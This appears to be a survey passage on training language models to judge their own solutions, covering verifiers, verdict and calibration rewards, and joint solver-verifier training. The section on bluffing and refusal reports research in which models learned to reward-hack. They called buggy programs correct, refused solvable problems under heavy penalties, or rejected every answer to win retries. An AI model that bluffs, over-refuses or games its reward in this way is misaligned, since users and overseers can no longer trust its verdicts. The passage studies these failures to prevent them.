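On the two word tasks, Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, generated the solutions and was also the base model for the verifier. The verifier trained on lists of two to four words and judged solutions for longer lists. Choosing among solutions with the reasoning verifier raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as with a perfect verifier. On GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%. The reasoning verifier beat the scoring layer on both kinds of task. However, the mathematics experiments are weaker evidence about self-verification, because one model judged another's solutions.

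The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, also raised Gemini's accuracy on the much harder competition problems of MATH500 from 28% to 44.6% when choosing among 32 solutions. It needed only about five solutions to match the scoring layer's accuracy with 32. V-STaR had also transferred from GSM8K to competition mathematics, but it was tested on 150 problems from the easiest level.

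Zhang and colleagues also tested both verifiers on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The verifiers had trained only on grade-school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Exam | Single attempt | Scoring layer | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
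| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a trained verifier, whether or not it reasons in writing. In high-school mathematics, the scoring layer adds 22.6 points and written reasoning adds only another 1.3. Reasoning helps more on the harder exams, where one would expect a score given without it to be least reliable. These exams still use problems with short, definite answers, so they test transfer to harder mathematics, not to a new kind of task.

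The reasoning verifier also uses far more computation than the scoring layer. With 32 solutions and 32 critiques of each, it writes 1,024 critiques per problem. A scoring layer reads each solution once, which *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues makes it attractive when compute is limited. On college mathematics, though, one critique per solution was enough for the reasoning verifier to beat the scoring layer. This may not hold for other verifiers, since *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that generative verifiers have often lagged behind scoring layers on benchmarks.

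### Mixing solving and judging

Since a generative verifier produces ordinary text, it can train on solutions and verdicts with the same kind of loss. Zhang and colleagues combined them as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$ is the loss for writing correct solutions and $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. They set $\lambda$ to 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the word tasks.

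Training on some solution data made the model a better verifier on every task, whether or not it wrote critiques, but too much of it made the model worse. This agrees with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that a language-modelling loss helps a scoring layer. Practice at solving problems therefore seems to help a model judge solutions, although Razin and colleagues showed that a model can learn to judge without being able to solve.

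Zhang and colleagues also found that adding critiques to a solver's training data helped it solve more problems. The gain was larger on the word tasks, where the critiques were flawless, than on GSM8K, where Gemini's critiques could contain errors. But they counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. A solver can improve on that measure by producing more varied attempts, so the result doesn't show that its individual answers became more reliable.

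### The limits of imitation

A verifier trained by imitation can learn its source's mistakes. The filter on the critiques checks only the final verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason stays in the training data.

The verifier's own critiques have this kind of flaw. In its critique of the Carol solution, it correctly flags the division of 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. But it also marks the previous step wrong for not converting 90 minutes into 1.5 hours, which that step had done. In another example, it marks a wrong equation for a person's age as correct and reports an error only in the last step. Both critiques still reach the right verdict, so the flaws don't affect the score, but they could mislead a solver that used the critiques to revise its work.

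To make the training data, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini a prompt with the reference solution under the heading "Expected Answer". The trained verifier has no reference, but it still writes "Expected Answer" in its critiques and fills in its own solution. In effect, it solves the problem again and compares the results. This works well if it can solve the problem, but otherwise it may reject a correct solution that differs from its invented reference.

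Zhang and colleagues point out that they didn't need a model stronger than the solver to write the critiques, because Gemini wrote both the solutions and the critiques. But Gemini was more capable than the Gemma models trained to imitate it. The trained Gemma verifiers even judged solutions better than Gemini did when it had no reference solution, but their training depended on critiques that Gemini wrote with a correct solution in view.

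Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a model can improve by imitating its own critiques. The model had to predict which of two responses people preferred, so the labels reflect preference, not correctness. Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.75% of the time before training and 67.4% after training on its own reasoning from the cases where it had chosen correctly. Using DPO instead to contrast reasoning that led to the right choice with reasoning that led to the wrong one raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the same as a conventional scoring model. Wrong critiques therefore seem as worth keeping as wrong solutions, at least for this kind of judgment.

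Imitation doesn't always work even when the critic is given a reference. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, got no gain from this approach on hard mathematics, which they attribute to training the verifier on text it didn't write. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, in which the verifier writes its own critiques and the correctness labels determine which ones to reinforce.

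## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate self-assessment

With reinforcement learning, a verifier no longer needs critiques to imitate. The training data only needs to contain solutions and their correctness labels.

### The verdict reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the verdict matches the correctness label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that a verifier judges the wrong gift-bag solution eight times and concludes "incorrect" six times and "correct" twice. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

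$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-0.75}{0.433}\approx+0.58,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.75}{0.433}\approx-1.73.$$

The update covers every token, so it reinforces the critiques in the six correct responses along with their verdicts. If only one verdict in eight were correct, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each. The update therefore reinforces a correct verdict much more strongly when correct verdicts are rare.

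If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero, so the verifier learns nothing from that solution. This matters little when the verdicts are right. When they are wrong, the verifier is making one of its most consistent mistakes, and any improvement has to come from training on other solutions.

The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the critique, so a lucky guess can reinforce a worthless critique, just as a lucky guess could get one past the filter on Gemini's critiques. Training still discourages guessing on average. In the group above, a guess has an expected reward of 0.5 and the mean is 0.75, so its expected advantage is about −0.58. But the signal is noisier than in training a solver, because a solver's guess is seldom right.

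### Heimdall

Shi and Jin used a close variant of this reward to train Heimdall, their verifier for competition mathematics. They trained it with PPO, giving +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. (In GRPO, using −1 instead of 0 for wrong verdicts would make no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.) On solutions to AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, Heimdall's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. In fewer than 20 training steps, it overtook o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 80.9% with a plain prompt. Shi and Jin attribute the fast early gain to minor adjustments. Later progress was slower, and the critiques kept getting longer.

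The critiques check solutions in two directions. Forward checking tests each step of the reasoning in order. Backward checking tests a conclusion against the conditions of the problem, for example by substituting a claimed formula for a sequence into the rule that defines the sequence. It can expose a wrong answer even if the verifier never finds the faulty step, but it only suits some kinds of problem.

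Taking a majority vote over as many as 64 verdicts per solution raised Heimdall's accuracy to about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 is the better test, because Shi and Jin used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep. The solver was right on 54.2% of the AIME 2025 problems, so a verifier that accepted every solution would be only about 54% accurate.

Accuracy levelled off as the number of verdicts grew, so the remaining mistakes are ones that Heimdall makes most of the time. They aren't confined to problems that are hard for the solver. On one problem, which the solver got right in 67% of its attempts, Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions, only slightly fewer than the roughly 21 mistakes that accepting every solution would have produced.

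### Training on verdicts alone

Shi and Jin trained Heimdall only to judge solutions, which a fixed solver wrote. Chen and colleagues trained models to judge solutions that the models themselves had just written, then measured how this affected their ability to solve problems.

Chen and colleagues started from the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and used problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used mathematics dataset. They trained one copy of each model for 1,000 GRPO steps only on solving problems. They trained another for 1,000 steps only on judging whether its own solutions were correct, using filtered and balanced samples of those solutions and never rewarding it for solving a problem correctly. Each step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. They then tested both copies on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging results over 16 attempts per problem.

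They also tried three ways of combining the two kinds of training. The first, a baseline from earlier work, rewards both skills in every step. The staged schedule trains on verdicts for 400 steps and then on solving for 600. The alternating schedule trains on solving but switches at regular intervals to training on verdicts, using solutions from the preceding solving phase. The table gives average solving accuracy in percent.

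| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Staged: verdicts, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only to judge solutions were, on average, about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them (second row), though some individual benchmarks showed large differences. The 7B model scored 74.7% on MATH500 after verdict training and 70.9% after solving training, but on AIME 2025 it scored 11.7% after verdict training and 18.1% after solving training.

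Solving training may not have been very hard to match, at least for the smallest model, because it added only two points in a separate test. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over many solutions from the 1.5B model. On MATH500, the vote was right 52.2% of the time before either kind of training, 54.2% after solving training and 55.2% after verdict training. These models had presumably already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and another 1,000 steps of either kind might mostly bring out skills they had.

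The comparison also favours verdict training by giving it more computation. In each step, the model writes 1,024 solutions and then 1,024 verdicts on them, twice as many responses as in a step of solving training.

The evidence for combining solution training with verdict training is weaker than the evidence for verdict training itself. Alternating between the two beat training on solutions alone at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. But the 3B model did slightly better when trained on verdicts alone than on any combination, and for the 1.5B model the staged schedule was no better than verdicts alone. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a one-point difference in the average could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues describe the schedules as hand-designed, and they didn't test models above 7 billion parameters or tasks outside mathematics.

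### Shorter solutions

Verdict training also led to shorter solutions than solving training. The 7B model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem after verdict training and 4,458 after solving training. The figures were 1,936 and 3,273 for the 3B model, and 1,227 and 1,604 for the 1.5B model.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to better checking within the chain of thought. A model that can tell when its reasoning has gone wrong can check at that point and skip empty remarks elsewhere. To test this idea, they collected the 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes, and had models continue from there. The model trained to give verdicts reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve problems did only marginally better than the untrained one.

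This is good evidence that the model got better at recovering from errors, but it doesn't follow that better recovery shortened the solutions. Reinforcement learning on hard problems often makes solutions longer, because a longer attempt is more likely to succeed. Verdict training puts no such pressure on solutions, so it may not have changed their length.

### Whether solving practice improves judging

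Chen and colleagues claim that the transfer runs in only one direction. Judging practice improves solving, they argue, but solving practice does not improve judging. Their main evidence follows the 1.5B model as it judges its own solutions during training. They also had all three models judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with these results in percent:

| Model | Before training | After solving practice | After judging practice |
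|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The claim holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest. The 7B model gained nearly the same amount from solving practice (4.4 points) as from judging practice (5.0). All these solutions came from another model, so the table doesn't show what happens when the 7B model judges its own. These are also raw accuracies, so part of a gain can come from approving more or fewer solutions rather than from getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This could explain part of the 1.5B model's gain, since it started at 45.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

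*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning across several subjects, reports more mixed results. It compares nine versions of Qwen3-4B. One had only supervised training, five were then trained further on a single domain (mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or using tools), and three combined the domains in different ways. Each version judged its own outputs in two ways, though none had been rewarded for its verdicts. In outcome judging, it saw only the final answer. In what the study calls process judging, it saw only the reasoning and decided whether it was sufficient to support a correct answer, which is a looser task than checking every step.

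Versions that solved more problems tended to be better at outcome judging, with a correlation of 0.63, and worse at process judging, with a correlation of −0.53. With only nine versions, neither correlation is very reliable, and one version strongly affects both. That version, trained on all the domains at once, solved problems well but scored only 58.1% in process judging, while every other version scored at least 77%. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.9 and −0.35. Much of the decline in process judging therefore comes from one way of mixing the training data. Practice with tools raised process judging from 83.3% to 91.1%.

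The positive correlation may be partly an artefact. A better solver has more correct solutions to judge, so a verifier that tends to approve will score higher without judging better. For example, the version trained to follow instructions satisfied 90.9% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of that skill, and its verdicts on those responses scored 87.4%. If that score is plain accuracy, as it appears to be, approving every response would have scored 90.9%.

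Together, the two studies support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues make. Training a model to solve problems sometimes makes it better at judging solutions and sometimes makes it worse, so anyone who wants a reliable verifier should train that skill directly.

### Rewarding a stated probability

Under a verdict reward, the verifier does best to say "correct" whether a solution is 55% or 99% likely to be correct, so the user can't tell which approvals to trust. An alternative is to have the model state a probability and reward it for how accurate that probability is.

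Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build this into the solver's own training. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The first term pays for a correct answer. The second, which statisticians call the Brier score, charges the squared error of the stated probability. If the answer's true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected reward is

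$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that, for any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Stating a confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49. Stating 0.5 earns 0.45, and stating 1 earns 0.40 because the three in ten answers that are wrong each lose a full point. Stating 0 earns nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong.

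The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, the best strategy is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a probability of 0, which incurs no penalty. The choice of penalty matters too. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, the reward becomes $c+c\ln q+(1-c)\ln(1-q)$. An honest model with an even chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 still receives 0. The wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem can arise when the penalty has no upper limit. When the penalty is limited, a large enough reward for correctness prevents the problem.

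### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate run, on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each HotpotQA question comes with background paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

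They compared RLCR with a model that was trained in the ordinary way, on correctness, and then asked for a probability. They also trained separate classifiers, each as large as the solver, to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct. The table shows accuracy and the calibration error of the stated probabilities, first on the kind of task used in training and then averaged over other tasks. For each training set, it includes whichever of the two main classifiers did better on the other tasks.

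| Training | Accuracy, same task | Error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On HotpotQA* | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| *On mathematics* | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
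| Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error while lowering accuracy on the training task by less than a point. The ordinary model's stated probabilities were almost useless. Its calibration error was 0.37 on HotpotQA, where it was right 63% of the time, and 0.46 on the other tasks, where it was right 53.9% of the time. These are the errors one would expect if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

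On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR still left an error of 0.21 to 0.25, which is roughly half the error of the ordinary model but large for anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer. The model's probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. When it gave several different answers to one question, at most one could be right, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks.

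A model can have low calibration error and still be unable to pick out its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 63% of the time and always gives a probability of 0.63 has no calibration error, but its probabilities don't help in choosing between answers. A better measure is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The ordinary HotpotQA model scored 0.50 and RLCR scored 0.69. In mathematics, the separate classifiers were clearly better than RLCR at telling right from wrong, scoring 0.78 to its 0.67, but using one requires a second large model.

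Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary HotpotQA model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis. For mathematics, they also tried first training the model briefly to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the calibration error on other tasks to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

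### How GRPO can produce overconfidence

The derivation above assumes that training maximises the average reward. Standard GRPO doesn't quite do this, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

Suppose that a verifier judges a kind of solution that is correct 70% of the time. Half of its responses state 0.7 and the other half 0.9, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the solution is correct, 0.7 earns −0.09 and 0.9 earns −0.01. If it is wrong, they earn −0.49 and −0.81. After subtracting the group's mean, the response "0.9" gets +0.04 in the first case and −0.16 in the second, for an average of

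$$0.7\times0.04-0.3\times0.16=-0.02.$$

Training should therefore discourage the overconfident response, but dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO reinforce it. The standard deviation is 0.04 when the answer is correct and 0.16 when it is wrong, so the response's advantage becomes +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The large penalty for being confidently wrong now counts no more than the small gain for being confidently right. Plain verdicts don't have this problem, since swapping the "correct" and "incorrect" labels leaves the spread of 0s and 1s unchanged.

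*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found the effect in practice with a logarithmic reward. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell, using outcomes from real experiments. Standard GRPO gave a calibration error of 0.29. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the error was 0.04, and PPO did about as well. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available.

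This kind of overconfidence is easy to miss when only verdict accuracy is checked. All the methods were 67% or 68% accurate on the gene task when Bereket and Leskovec counted any probability above 0.5 as a "yes". Damani and colleagues had left out the division when they trained RLCR.

### When rewards teach bluffing or refusal

In the work described so far, the checker could score any response. Often, though, a checker can confirm only one of the two verdicts, correct or incorrect. Unit tests, for example, can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study what a model learns when the verdict that can't be confirmed is rewarded without a check.

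In their coding task, a model reads a short Python function. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which earns $r$ if a program confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. Or it can answer "correct", which always earns $b$. Bottman and Oblomkov leave that answer unchecked on purpose, so that each buggy function stands in for one whose bug the tests would miss. Calling such a function correct is a bluff, and it never fails to pay. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Bluffing therefore pays better whenever

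$$\frac{pr}{b}<1.$$

One 3-billion-parameter coding model found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training. At that rate, the reward for a valid counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct", or the model would earn more on average by calling a wrong solution correct.

The rule worked well across seven combinations of task and starting model, including a logic task and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked response nearly every time, while runs well below 1 usually did. Some runs just below 1 recovered because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the checker's initial average rate, so the model had no reason to improve.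 In nine matched pairs of runs with ratios below 1, five of the checker runs slid towards bluffing but ended mostly honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing.

Rewarding a model more for finding bugs can make it reject correct programs, because what it learns from buggy programs also affects how it judges correct ones. At a ratio of 2, two code models still called correct programs correct about 78% of the time, roughly as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time. In one run that trained only on buggy programs, the model called every correct program buggy within 30 steps. These are single runs of small models, so the exact limits may not carry over, but a reward can clearly make a model too ready to call programs either correct or buggy.

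The same arithmetic explains blanket refusal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, so refusing earns more once $\lambda$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. For a small Qwen model that was right on 70% of its grade-school problems, this threshold is about 2.3. The model still answered at a penalty of about 3, above the threshold, but at a penalty of about 9 it ended up refusing almost every problem, including many it could have solved.

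RLCR's reward doesn't push the model to give up. Stating a probability of 0 always earns 0. If the model instead attempts an answer and honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct, it earns $p^2$ on average, which is never less than 0. Users can still choose to ignore answers below some stated probability.

A model that has learned to bluff may still contain usable information about the truth. For the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning and then left the classifier unchanged. In ten runs that collapsed into bluffing, it still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cut-off, it now classified most of the false cases as true, as the model's own answers did.

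## Training solver and verifier in one model

Chen and colleagues trained a single model to solve problems and judge solutions, but in separate phases. Most other joint methods train both skills throughout one run, so the model learns to verify the solutions it currently produces. The alternative is to train separate models for solving and verifying.

### One model or two

The simplest reason to use one model as both solver and verifier is that it saves memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, and a separate verifier of the same size needs another 14.

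A separate verifier can also fall behind the solver. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, argue that reinforcement learning gives a solver a narrow style that a verifier trained on ordinary solutions doesn't recognise. With 16 solutions per problem, picking the one an outside scoring model rated highest gave an average accuracy of 45.4% over five mathematics benchmarks, while a majority vote gave 48.3%. This result fits their explanation, but a weak scoring model would also produce it. A separate verifier could also keep up with the solver if it trained on the solver's new solutions.

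Training one model to both solve and verify can let practice at one skill improve the other, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found with supervised training. But a single model also carries its misreadings of a problem from solving into verifying. Using two models does little to fix this unless they come from different base models, because two copies of one base model start with the same misconceptions.

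### One training step

*FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual joint objective as a solving reward combined with a verdict reward. With a weight $\lambda$ on the verdict, it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_{\text{solve}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,I)}\big[r_{\text{verdict}}(x,y,v)\big]\Big],$$

averaged over problems $x$. The same model $\pi_\theta$ writes the solution $y$ and then, given the instruction $I$ to judge it, the verdict $v$.

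RISE, the method that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, introduced, stays close to this formula. One step goes as follows, with the gift-bag problem as an example:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. Say that five of its gift-bag solutions end in 24 and three in 18.
2. An automatic checker gives each solution a score: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one, and −1 if the answer isn't in the required box.
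3. The training program picks 128 of the 8,192 solutions and puts each into a new prompt with its problem and the scoring rules. The model writes eight critiques of each solution and ends each critique with a predicted score. For an $18 solution, it earns the full reward by predicting −0.5.
4. PPO updates the model on all 9,216 responses together.

RISE has no explicit $\lambda$. The share of critiques in the batch, here one in nine, serves the same purpose. As Liu and colleagues raised the number of critiques to match the number of solutions, verification kept improving and solving changed little.

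Step 4 trains the model on each response using only that response's own reward, which departs from the formula. This is useful because some solutions are easier to judge than others, so a solver that maximised $J$ would have an incentive to write solutions that are obviously right or obviously wrong. RISE gives the solution's tokens no share of the verdict reward, though the two tasks can still affect each other through the shared weights.

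### Fresh solutions and recent ones

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 competition problems and compared them with copies trained only to solve. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of each model's verdicts on its own solutions to five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy the RISE model would have had if it had judged every solution wrong, assuming all its answers were boxed.

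| Model | Solving only | RISE | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

The improvement over solving-only training is large, but much of it must come from the model rejecting more solutions. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model solved 2.9% of the problems and its verdicts were 85.0% accurate, but rejecting every solution would have scored about 97%. MATH500 gives better evidence of verification skill. The same model solved 54.6% of those problems and its verdicts were 75.9% accurate, which is higher than it would have scored by always accepting or always rejecting.

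Liu and colleagues also trained models to judge a fixed set of solutions, collected beforehand from a model that had finished training on solving alone. These models solved problems about as well as RISE but were much worse at judging their own solutions. This is good evidence for using fresh solutions, and it would apply equally to a separate verifier.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues are slightly less strict. They keep solutions from the last few training steps in a buffer and mix prompts asking for verdicts on them with new problems. They found that a plain 0-or-1 verdict reward didn't work, because correct solutions soon dominated the buffer. So they made the reward depend on $p$, the share of the solver's attempts at the problem that were correct. Accepting a correct solution earns $2(1-p)$, rejecting a wrong one earns $2p$, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

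If the solver gets a problem right in six of eight attempts, then $p=0.75$, and the verifier earns 0.5 for accepting a correct solution and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. A verifier that accepts everything averages 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, one that rejects everything averages 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and a perfect one averages 0.75. Under this weighting, always accepting and always rejecting earn the same average reward for every value of $p$, so the verifier can't increase its reward just by recognising that a problem is easy. That would remove the difficulty shortcut without discarding any data.

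Standard GRPO cancels most of this weighting, though. All the verdicts in a group concern the same solution, so every right verdict in the group gets the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as a reward of 1 would. The weights matter only when they are zero, which happens when the solver got every attempt right or every attempt wrong. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues' code follows their equations, their reward therefore acts like Shi and Jin's filter. Leaving out the division would restore the intended weighting.

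The resulting verifier was better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had several models judge its 500 solutions to MATH500, of which 418 were correct. The counts below follow from their reported accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the share of correct solutions accepted).

| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct solutions accepted (of 418) | Wrong solutions rejected (of 82) |
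|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 87.2% | 414 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 402 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 411 | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | 418 | 33 |

The trained model was more accurate than GPT-4o, but it accepted 60 of its 82 wrong solutions. Accepting every solution would have given 83.6% accuracy. After joint training, the smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, judged its AIME 2024 solutions with 56.7% accuracy, up from 38.0% before training. About 43% of those solutions were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been about as accurate.

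### Verdict and revision in one conversation

In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model solves a problem, judges its solution in the next turn, and writes a second solution only if it judged the first one wrong. During training, a checker rewards both solutions and the verdict. Revising only after a rejection matters because models trained to revise every time soon learned to repeat their first answer.

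Reinforcement learning normally counts the reward for a later turn towards earlier turns too, since early moves can set up later successes. When the same model solves and verifies over several turns, this makes the verifier unreliable. Rejecting a solution allows another attempt, which can earn another reward, so the model has an incentive to reject even correct solutions.

Suppose that a solution has a probability $c$ of being right. Say the second attempt is right 90% of the time if the first was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If the second attempt's reward also counts towards the verdict, accepting earns $c$ on average and rejecting earns

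$$(1-c)+0.9c+0.2(1-c)=1.2-0.3c.$$

Rejecting a solution earns a higher expected reward until $c$, the verifier's confidence that the solution is right, passes 0.92. Even at 90% confidence, the verifier does better to reject. When Jiang and colleagues let the reward from one turn affect updates to other turns, their verifier ended up calling every answer wrong. They fixed this by updating each turn only on its own reward, which brings the threshold back to 0.5.

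Jiang and colleagues also normalise advantages separately for solutions and verdicts, and add a bonus when a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one. Together these changes raised final accuracy on MATH500 from 64.7% to 65.2% for a 1.5B model, but neither helped alone. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar separation to models that read images and give both an answer and a score for it in a single response.

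PAG's verifiers rejected far more wrong solutions than those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 94.2% of its correct MATH500 solutions and rejected 76.4% of its wrong ones, for a verification accuracy of 90.7%. The 1.5B version accepted 91.2% of its correct solutions and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81.7%.

Before training, the 1.5B model scored 30.3%. It accepted 52.9% of correct solutions but rejected only 4.4% of wrong ones. Many of its responses probably contained no usable verdict and counted as errors, since a verifier that always gave a verdict would be unlikely to show this pattern. If so, part of the gain comes from learning the format.

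Good verdicts improved the answers only modestly. The 1.5B model correctly rejected about a quarter of all its first solutions, but revision raised its accuracy by three points, from 62.2% to 65.2%. The model failed to fix most of the solutions it had correctly rejected.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar loop, in which the model alternates between solving and verifying until it accepts a solution. Training begins with supervised learning on 3,000 to 5,000 examples per model. Each example contains up to three of the model's own failed attempts, each followed by a verification that catches the failure, and ends with a correct solution. The loss excludes the failed attempts so that the model isn't trained to reproduce the mistakes it learns to catch. When asked for verifications, existing models tended to solve the problem again and compare answers, so the researchers also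 collected verifications using a prompt that forbade this, hoping for a fresh look at the solution.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways to assign credit in the reinforcement learning that follows. The first rewards the whole conversation according to its last solution. The verdicts do receive credit, but an extra attempt brings no extra reward because only the last one counts. With the numbers above, rejecting earns $0.2+0.7c$, which beats accepting only when $c$ is below two thirds. The second method rewards every solution and every verdict separately, and compares each with others that have the same history of successes and failures. For example, it compares a second attempt that follows a correct rejection only with other attempts in that position. They found that separate rewards made the intermediate steps more accurate, which might suit weaker models, while rewarding the last solution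 worked better for stronger ones.

S²R raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. A copy of the same model, trained to imitate a similar amount of reasoning from the larger QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 80.2%. The 51.0% baseline is uncertain, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 62.0%. The 11-point difference apparently comes from how the model was prompted and graded, which is a good reason to compare joint training with solving-only training rather than with the untrained model.

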